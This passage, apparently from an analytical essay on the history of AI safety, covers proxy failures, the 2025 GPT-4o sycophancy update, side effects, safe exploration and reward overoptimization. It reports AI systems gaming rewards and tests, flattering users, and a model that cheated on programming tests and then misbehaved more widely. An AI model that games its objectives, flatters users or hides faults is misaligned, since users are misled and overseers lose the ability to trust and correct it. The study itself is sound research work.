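Jacobs and Wallach say that tests like these could have revealed some harms in advance. This is plausible for the hospital algorithm, because the health records needed to test it already existed. But the faults in their example systems were already public, so the examples don't show how many faults the tests would find in a system that nobody suspects.

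### Clicks and what people say they want

A recommender system chooses a few posts or videos for each person from a huge supply. Its designers would like to show people things they value, but they can't ask about every item. They can record clicks, replies and viewing time whenever someone uses the service, so they treat these as signs of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour in this way "revealed preferences".

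These signals, known together as engagement, each have a weakness. People may click on a misleading headline and regret it a moment later. Viewing time is harder to inflate this way because disappointed viewers can leave, but people also spend time on things they would rather not have seen. A reply may be a complaint. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

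Critics suspected that ranking by engagement promoted angry and divisive posts. This is hard to establish, because someone who sees many angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people. Studies of YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

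Milli and colleagues tried to separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods of analysis beforehand.

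They reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings varied among the recent tweets. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices.

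The results on what users wanted were more mixed. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for most of what these people wanted to see, but a poor one for politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranking algorithm than without it, so a company that looked only at time spent would have seen no problem.

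As an exploratory analysis, the researchers also ranked each person's tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, and a platform that optimized it might show them little except their own opinions. The analysis had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from all available tweets might do better.

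The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study measured immediate reactions. Experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on how people felt about political opponents in general. But no experiment of that kind can show how writers adapt when a platform rewards anger for years.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety research group, paid for the study, so it isn't evidence that researchers outside AI safety found the problem independently.

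### Thumbs up for flattery

User approval became a proxy again when developers used it to train language models. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

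A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

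An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that would each look harmless alone can together make training favour flattery. Suppose a balanced answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the first change makes approval a fifth of the reward, the balanced answer gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 and the flattering one gets 6.6, so training favours balance. If the second raises approval's share to two-fifths, the totals become 6.8 and 7.2, and training favours flattery.

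OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. It then gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

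The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had added to training. Passi and Barocas had described this weakness in 2019, when they warned that test data can share the errors of the training labels. The expert testers, whose judgment didn't depend on users' ratings, were the only check that worked. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a release over behaviour such as deception or a troubling personality, even when the metrics looked good.

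This is the company's own early assessment, and it published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs-up signal therefore probably contributed, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

Replacing human raters with a model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge other models' answers. A developer might check such a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. If people reward flattery, a judge whose ratings match theirs will reward it too, just as COMPAS's scores would match those of other programs that count arrests.

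### Whose target, and how much pressure?

Unlike Sims or Bainbridge, most of these critics published after *Concrete Problems*, so dates alone can't show that they worked independently of AI safety. Citations offer some evidence of independence. The 45 references in the main text of the hospital study include earlier fairness research, such as work by Passi and Barocas, but nothing from AI safety and neither Goodhart nor Campbell. Mullainathan, an economist, may well have known the economic literature on measured targets, but his study still looks like a separate discovery of the proxy problem, and label choice is its central message.

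Fairness critics and safety researchers explain proxy failures differently. The critics ask who chose the target and who bears the harm. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that use prediction to decide how to spend financial aid. A university can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money among four richer students who would each pay the remaining $15,000 of tuition. The second choice brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. An algorithm that finds those four students does what the university intended, so this isn't specification gaming. But poorer applicants still lose out, and a researcher who looks only for gaps between the objective and the designer's intention will miss that harm.

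Critics can also point out that the hospital algorithm did harm because it predicted the wrong label, not because it optimized too hard. A random selection of patients would have been 11.9 percent Black, the share in the whole sample, compared with 17.7 percent for the algorithm's selection. Black patients were sicker on average and so cost more, and even a biased prediction of cost found some of them. Optimizing the proxy less is a natural remedy if optimization pressure is the cause, but here it would have helped Black patients less.

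Safety researchers can fairly reply that a different label is still a proxy. The hospital's model only predicts costs and has no way to raise them. A system that acts, or is trained through reward, can find ways to score well that weren't in the data when someone chose the label. Krcah's creatures did this even after he changed how he scored their jumping. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but problems arose when training pushed a model towards approval. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing a proxy, which explains this better than asking who chose the target.

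The same reply applies to the tests Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Users' ratings might agree well with experts' judgments of ordinary answers but not of the unusual ones that training on those ratings produces, as in the extremal case of Goodhart's law. Jacobs and Wallach leave room for this concern because they ask about the consequences of using a measure, but a developer would have to repeat the tests as the model changed.

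The two approaches also differ over what counts as the correct target. Safety researchers often write as if a designer has one intention and the difficulty is conveying it to a machine. Jacobs and Wallach argue that some constructs, including fairness, have several conflicting meanings, and that arguments over which formula to use are often really about values. Putting these arguments in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. Neither better optimization nor a more cautious optimizer can settle a dispute about values.

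The critics' case did not depend on machines becoming more capable. The hospital algorithm was an ordinary statistical predictor, and it mattered because health systems applied tools like it to so many people. Obermeyer and colleagues expected to find the same problem in credit, hiring and policing, and they thought better labels could fix it. The cases they studied gave them no reason to ask what would happen if the system choosing the patients could also work out how to change the label.

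## How separate were the communities, and what did AI safety borrow?

Obermeyer's hospital study cited nothing from AI safety. AI safety's own borrowing is easier to trace, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave the safety community much of its technical agenda, has 170 references and comments on how much earlier work its authors knew of. The paper describes five problems: reward hacking, scalable oversight, distribution shift, negative side effects (damage a system does to things its objective leaves out) and safe exploration (letting a system try unfamiliar actions without causing serious harm).

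### What the 2016 paper credited

Amodei and colleagues wrote that much had already been published on distribution shift and safe exploration, but less on reward hacking, side effects and, to a lesser extent, scalable oversight. They suggested this was because side effects are rarer in simple environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Lehman's account of evolutionary computation suggests another reason, since researchers in that field seldom published the cases of gamed objectives they saw.

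"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites Thompson's evolved circuits, Bird and Layzell's radio, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which Amodei and colleagues wanted to turn into more realistic experiments. It does not cite Sims, Lenat, Feldt or Schoenauer.

Amodei and colleagues cite a 1984 book by Goodhart for Goodhart's law. But the sentence they put in quotation marks is a close variant of one Strathern wrote in 1997, so they probably knew the law in its popular form. They cite neither Campbell nor Holmstrom and Milgrom.

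"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) took an example from online advertising, where Léon Bottou and colleagues had studied feedback loops. If an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, people click on them more, so a brief burst of clicks can make an advertisement permanently dominant. A year later, Ensign and colleagues analysed a similar loop in predictive policing.

The paper's discussion of distribution shift draws on Shimodaira's weights and several econometric methods. Some of its authors had also seen the problem while training speech recognition systems, which can be highly confident in wrong transcriptions of noisy speech. Because the same people had both the theory and the experience, it is hard to separate what they borrowed from what they had observed.

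"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, warns that a person who checks an agent's exploratory actions may face too many of them, or that the actions may come too fast to judge. Bainbridge had made much the same point about plant operators in 1983. Human factors researchers had studied the problem for decades, but none of the paper's 170 references comes from their field. Amodei and colleagues may have worked the point out for themselves or absorbed it as common knowledge.

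AI safety researchers had personal contact with agent theorists. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Orseau, Dewey and Hadfield-Menell in its acknowledgements. But there was some distance within AI safety itself. The paper places the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a "futurist community", and describes the latter's work as more philosophical than its own.

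### Are bad objectives just mistakes?

Amodei and colleagues proposed six general causes of reward hacking. They thought looking for general causes was more useful than treating bad objectives as unrelated "failures in competence by individual designers", because the examples came from so many fields.

One problem is that an agent usually sees only part of what its designer cares about. A cleaning robot that gets reward when it sees no mess can earn it by closing its eyes. Another is that larger systems have more places for an exploitable fault. If each part of a system independently has a 1 percent chance of containing one, the chance of at least one fault is about 10 percent with 10 parts and about 95 percent with 300. More careful engineering lowers the chance of a fault in each part, but adding parts can cancel the gain.

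Rewards may also depend on abstract concepts that a neural network has to learn, and such networks can be fooled in the ways that Biggio and Szegedy found. Goodhart's law and feedback loops are two further causes. In the paper's example of Goodhart's law, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The last cause is that physical parts, such as sensors or transistors, have to compute the reward, which makes wireheading possible.

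This argument is stronger than a collection of anecdotes because it gives reasons to expect the fault in systems that nobody has built. It is less convincing as evidence of a single problem with a single solution. Capping the reward would remove the incentive for strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. They also concede that in the simple systems of 2016 such problems might not occur, or might be easy to correct. Someone who accepted all six causes could therefore still have expected ordinary engineering to be enough for some time.

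### Side effects and the First Law of Robotics

In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that breaks a vase while moving boxes. They credit an informal 2012 piece by the safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with discussing the problem earlier. They mention a much earlier and more formal treatment only near the end, in a short survey of other calls for work on safety.

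*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni built software agents at the University of Washington. In one of their examples, an agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In another, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

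They proposed two kinds of instruction for agents that plan a sequence of actions before carrying it out. A "dont-disturb" instruction names a condition C that the agent must never make false. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after action j, then for every particular case of C and every j

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

For the disk, C could be "f is on tape or f is still a file", applied to every file f. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would break this condition. Deleting paper.tex would break it unless the file were already on tape. The agent can add a step that copies the file to tape first. Otherwise it must find another way to free space, or refuse the order if there is none.

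The condition covers only new damage. If an instruction protects the privacy of someone's files and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. This keeps instructions from contradicting each other, because an agent can always satisfy all of them by changing nothing.

A "restore" instruction allows temporary disorder. An agent searching old mail may have to decompress some files, and "restore" requires it to compress them again by the end. If Wₙ describes the world after the last action, the rule is

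if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's order and the order above restore. So an agent should refuse to delete the files, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed. To follow restore instructions, the agent first finds a plan for the goal and then adds cleanup steps. This can fail if the first plan makes a mess that can't be undone, even though another plan would have made none. Weld and Etzioni accepted the risk because searching all the plans could take far too long, and they thought most actions in software and in kitchens were reversible.

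Someone has to write down each condition in advance, and Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid exactly that, since a room contains many kinds of vase. One idea they considered was a general penalty on change, such as

d(sᵢ, s₀)

the distance between the present state sᵢ and the initial state s₀. But an agent with this penalty would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. They therefore suggested comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, although doing nothing can itself be harmful if the agent is holding a heavy box.

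"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalizing an agent's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores very low on this measure, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

Weld and Etzioni did not have to deal with other people's changes in their 1994 paper, because they assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state and is the only thing that changes it. They named weakening these assumptions as the most important open question. In a shared office, where a colleague might delete a file, their definition would have to distinguish the colleague's changes from the agent's, which is the problem that Amodei and colleagues worked on 22 years later. Both groups were therefore working on the same problem at different stages. The 1994 paper also distinguishes damage that must never happen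 from a mess that the agent can clean up later. This would have been useful to a safety researcher who started from the paper, because a simple distance from the initial state doesn't make that distinction.

Safety was the central concern of Weld and Etzioni's earlier paper. They subtitled it "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. They credited earlier planning research by Robert Wilensky and Marc Luria on conflicting goals and by Kristian Hammond and colleagues on plans for cleaning up, and asked how their proposal related to the older field of software safety. They are better described as AI safety researchers who worked before the community existed than as outsiders who came across its problem. A 2009 collection on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted their paper, but the paper seems to have had little influence on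 the 2016 discussion of side effects, where nobody mentions it.

### Safe exploration and control theory

A learning agent has to try actions that don't look best on current information, or it may never find better ones. The simplest way to do this is to act at random now and then. Suppose a helicopter is flying near the ground, where one in ten of the available actions causes a crash, and its controller at each step has a 1 percent chance of picking a random action. The risk of a crash is then 0.1 percent per step. Over 1,000 such steps, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

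Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and cited two existing reviews instead of repeating them. Some of the methods they list come from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines stable. H-infinity control, for example, means choosing a controller that performs as well as possible under the worst disturbance of a given size, much as Scarf's newsvendor prepares for the worst pattern of demand.

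Reachability analysis works out from which states a machine can still avoid danger. Imagine a small drone that is falling at 10 metres per second and can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second each second. It needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. At a height of 30 metres, it can spend another second on an experiment that doesn't change its speed, because it will still have 20 metres left. At 15 metres, the same experiment would leave only 5, so a trusted controller should take over before it begins. John Lygeros, Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry published a method for designing controllers from such calculations in 1999. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel defined safe exploration for learning agents as staying where the agent can undo its actions, which recalls the reversible actions that made Weld and Etzioni's agents easy to keep tidy.

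The calculation for the drone works because someone knows how fast it falls and how hard it can brake. A control engineer usually starts with equations that describe the system, whereas a learning agent often explores because it lacks them. Amodei and colleagues saw a similar limit in the common practice of programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low. This works when designers know the few things that could go wrong, but Amodei's group doubted that anyone could list all the possible failures of an agent running a power grid. Control theory gave safety researchers a clear statement of the problem and some of the solutions, but left them to handle the case in which nobody has a reliable model.

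### Which way the ideas went

The table shows the earliest clear statement of each problem among the works discussed so far, and how the 2016 paper treated it. There may be earlier statements, especially of safe exploration.

| Problem | Earliest clear statement | Does *Concrete Problems* cite it? | Which way ideas flowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Schoenauer and colleagues, 1999 | No, but it cites Thompson and the evolved radio | From evolutionary computation to AI safety, and back from 2018 |
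| Wireheading | Lenat, 1983, in one program; Yudkowsky, 2001, in general | Neither, but it cites Ring and Orseau, Dewey and Hibbard | From Lenat to Yudkowsky, then both ways between agent theory and AI safety |
| Distribution shift | Schlimmer and Granger, 1986, as concept drift | No, but it cites Shimodaira and later work on drift | From statistics and econometrics to AI safety |
| Human oversight | Bainbridge, 1983 | No, and it cites no other human factors research | No visible flow in 2016 |
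| Scalable oversight | Paul Christiano's informal essays, from about 2015 | Yes; Christiano is a co-author | Began within AI safety, with methods from machine learning |
| Proxy failure | Ridgway, 1956 | No, but it cites Goodhart | From economics to AI safety |
| Side effects | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Yes, but not where it discusses side effects | Little visible flow |
| Safe exploration | Lygeros and colleagues, 1999, in control; Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012, for learning agents | Yes, both | From control theory to AI safety |

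Ideas also flowed out of AI safety, as when Lehman's 2019 chapter brought the 2016 list back to evolutionary computation. Within AI safety, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned much of the list into small test environments, including ones for side effects, safe exploration and distribution shift. Each environment uses a performance score that the agent can't see to measure whether the agent behaved as intended. Its co-authors Orseau and Everitt had already worked on the theory of wireheading, one of the problems the environments test for.

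Safety researchers also collected examples that others had noticed. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind published a list of specification gaming examples and invited readers to add more. The list began with about 30 examples from several existing lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues. By 2020, DeepMind counted around 60. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the behaviour in *Specification gaming* (2020), and many people now use their definition.

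Krakovna discovered few if any of the examples herself, and later estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours. But she found that the list changed how people responded. People who hear of one gamed objective often suggest a way to close that loophole, but they are less likely to think such a fix is enough when there are fifty examples. Most of the people behind the examples had recognized a fault in one system. Collecting the examples made it easier to see a class of faults, without any new experiments.

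### Measuring the distance

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how connected the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are, which the citations in a single paper can't show. AI ethics here includes the fairness research discussed earlier. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 about safety, ethics or both. About 45 percent of these matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

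They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same group. This was a stronger preference than in comparison networks with shuffled labels. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random.

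These results show a real division, but a less complete one than the headline figure of 83.1 percent suggests. In the same data, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Two authors with wholly separate records can't share a paper, because that paper would appear in both records. Every collaboration across the divide therefore involves someone with a mixed record, and the headline figure depends on how one counts such people.

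Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

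The choice of keywords also affects how papers are classified. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law", so a paper about a badly chosen label might be counted only as ethics if it used the vocabulary of fairness. And researchers can read work by people they never co-author with. The data begin in 2020, so they don't show how separate the fields were when most of the recognitions in the table took place.

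Roytburg and Miller attribute the division partly to disagreement over priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to human extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Even with these disagreements, the two sides could have found the same fault and differed over whether it mattered more in a hospital or in a future superintelligence.

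*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a literature review, gives a different impression, concluding that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technology. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential preprints, and narrowed the results to 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which had worried Box and Huber. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained papers on agents that accept correction and agents that can change their own code.

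That conclusion depends partly on the search. The search term "robust" brings in a lot of work from statistics and control engineering, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. Their exclusion rules also required each paper to state a need for safe AI, so the review covers more than robust statistics. But similar vocabulary and methods show only that fields overlap in subject matter, not that the people in them read each other's work.

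In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared the histories of AI safety, fair machine learning and what they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, which covers robots, self-driving cars and other machines that work around people. They wrote that these fields have "substantive overlaps" but lack cross-pollination, and that each formed around a different danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fairness, and physical accidents for autonomy.

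The study of autonomy descends from both human factors research and control theory. In an example from Andrus and colleagues, a self-driving car plans a lane change by predicting what other drivers will do, and a reachability rule can take over if they do something else. So the two literatures that differ most in the table, one absent from the 2016 references and the other prominent in them, had already been combined in a neighbouring field. Andrus and colleagues compared histories and didn't count citations or collaborations, so their account is better at explaining why researchers might not talk to each other than at showing how rarely they do.

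### What the 2016 list left out

Work from outside the safety community can also test whether the community's list included the right problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems on it with real failures and argued that the list missed much of what went wrong.

Raji and Dobbe's main cases for safe exploration are two fatal crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. A phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip. Uber's managers could check on their operators afterwards but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an inadequate safety culture. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system but did not do so in time, and investigators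 named overreliance on automation among the causes. Raji and Dobbe concluded that in both cases people failed to use a safety feature they had.

For side effects, they chose a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix had exposed through a competition to improve its recommendations. They argued that it is a mistake to assume designers mean well, because a company may knowingly accept harm to other people. For scalable oversight, they chose a cancer adviser that IBM's Watson team developed with a Houston hospital. The project cost the hospital $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from accessing patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers. This example matches its problem less closely, because the difficulty was access to data rather than the effort needed to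 judge the system's work.

The paper by Amodei and colleagues already answers part of this criticism. They limited it to accidents, in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does another, and said that they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. They also described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests. The Netflix case therefore falls outside the paper's stated scope, and it doesn't show that the problems within that scope are unreal.

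A defender can add that accidents usually have several causes. A car that had recognized the pedestrian, or had slowed down when its classification was uncertain, might not have needed an attentive operator. Technical work on distribution shift could have helped with that, regardless of how Uber was managed.

But the crashes were accidents by the 2016 definition, so the limited scope doesn't excuse leaving out their causes. Amodei and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent ask a person before trying something risky or when it meets an unfamiliar situation. The Tesla and Uber cases show how poorly that can work when nobody has designed the person's job with care, and Bainbridge's work explains why. The criticism is right on this point, because the missing citations left out research relevant to the paper's own suggestion.

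Raji and Dobbe also wanted researchers to test their categories against actual failures instead of deriving them from theory. Some people within AI safety agreed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) observed that the field had done limited work with public reports of real incidents, and proposed a way to classify their technical causes. This system draws on real incidents but leaves out management and safety culture, which the crash investigators had emphasized. Dobbe made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and Geiger were still listing organizational lessons from earlier disasters that people who build AI had not learned, in *Unsafe at any AUC*.

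## What separates a local failure from a recognized catastrophic risk?

The Uber and Tesla crashes were fatal, but investigators could work out what had gone wrong, and other companies could learn from their findings. Anyone who sees a catastrophic risk in such failures has to expect that learning from accidents will stop being enough. That expectation combines four claims: the failures share causes, they get worse as systems become more capable, fixing them afterwards stops working, and the harm can be vast or irreversible.

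People can accept some of these claims without the others. Schoenauer's group treated faulty fitness functions as a general problem but gave no reason to expect the problem to grow. Bainbridge expected oversight to get harder as automation improved, but she had in mind disasters in a single plant or aircraft. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 argument about an agent that guards its reward against people relies on all four claims.

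If each of the four claims is 80 percent likely given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A sceptic can therefore doubt the conclusion without refuting any single claim. But the calculation somewhat understates the case for catastrophic risk, because a failure with a unique cause could still be disastrous in a powerful enough system.

### Do the failures share causes?

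Similar stories can't establish that failures share a cause. Better evidence would be a mechanism that predicts failures in systems nobody has built, or a remedy that works on several failures at once. The 2016 paper tried to supply such a mechanism.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered "misalignment" as a general description of many problems with different names, including reward hacking, side effects and resistance to being switched off. In all of these, the system acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. But problems that fit the same description can have different causes and need different remedies, just as malaria and influenza both produce fever but need different drugs. A model that misreads X-rays from a new hospital may have had the right objective but too little data.

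Researchers can get stronger evidence by producing one failure and checking whether others follow. In Anthropic's study of November 2025, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Measures of misbehaviour rose clearly when models started to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. This correlation between runs links failures that could otherwise have passed for separate bugs, though something else about the runs that learned to hack could have contributed.

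### Do they get worse as systems improve?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under stated conditions, stronger optimization does harm when the objective leaves out some of what matters. Experiments can show whether anything like those conditions arises in practice.

In one model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The designer gives a robot an objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world step by step until its score is as close as possible to the maximum achievable. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

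If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

An attribute at its lowest level isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore asked when the designer's true utility U must end up below any level u that one cares to name. They found two conditions. Let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that a state s of the world is possible. The set of states with

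C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be compact for every u, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

A small example with invented numbers shows what both conditions do. A social network has revenue a and user well-being w, each measured from an ordinary level of 0. Each unit of revenue costs a unit of well-being, so a + w can't exceed 0. The designer's true utility is

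U = 10 − 2^(−a) − 2^(−w)

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The robot's objective is revenue alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.88 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.06 |

The network starts in the top row, with happy users and little revenue. At first the robot makes things better, because revenue is scarce. After the second row, each further unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the revenue is worth. If well-being cannot fall below −2, the robot stops in the third row and the designer has lost nothing overall. If it can fall to −4, the designer ends up much worse off, although revenue has risen at every step.

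The theorem treats capability only implicitly, by assuming that the robot can reach the best state for its objective. Capability matters because it affects how far down the table a system can go. A weak robot might get stuck in the second row and look like a success. The theorem also assumes that the objective is the robot's only connection to the designer's wishes, which fits an agent trained from scratch on a single reward better than it fits a language model.

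In 2022 two groups measured how real learning systems behave. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and used its judgments to train smaller ones. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly and checked them against the large one. The simplest way of selecting was to generate n answers and keep the best. In that case the true score followed

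R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the answers the language model would ordinarily give, α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly the gains reverse. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.83, the best of 147 has 1.00, and the best of 60,000 has 0.66. The small reward model would give the last of these the highest score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on larger searches of up to 60,000.

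The result supports the claim that harm grows with optimization more than the claim that harm grows with capability. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes, and the larger one did not over-optimize more; its true score peaked at almost the same d. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem, so a developer who improves the measure along with the system might keep the problem from growing. Gao and colleagues advised caution about extending their results, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and more capable ones might not follow the same trends.

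Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the size of agents trained on nine flawed objectives in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. In one of the traffic simulations, the true goal included short commutes, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks merged an automated car onto a highway by slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving and raised the average speed but prevented the stopped car from completing its commute.

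On five of the nine objectives, the larger agents earned less true reward, and on four of those five the drop came suddenly at a certain size. Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller agents would have missed the drop. In most cases the flawed reward and the true one were still strongly correlated, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have found nothing wrong.

Two of the five failures depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the larger agents lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true goal was to keep costs down for a poorer patient. In the pandemic simulation, the larger agent kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. It failed because it imposed restrictions before the public could see a need for them, and its objective ignored the political consequences.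 On one of the video game objectives, larger agents did better on both the training objective and the true reward. The traffic results are harder to dispute, but the agents were small networks trained in simulations on objectives that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

Later work found the same rise and fall of the true score in other training methods but did not settle the role of capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that use no separate reward model. With these methods, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length, the opposite of what the catastrophic view would predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of more preference data, so developers cannot use their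 work to determine how much extra human feedback would be enough.

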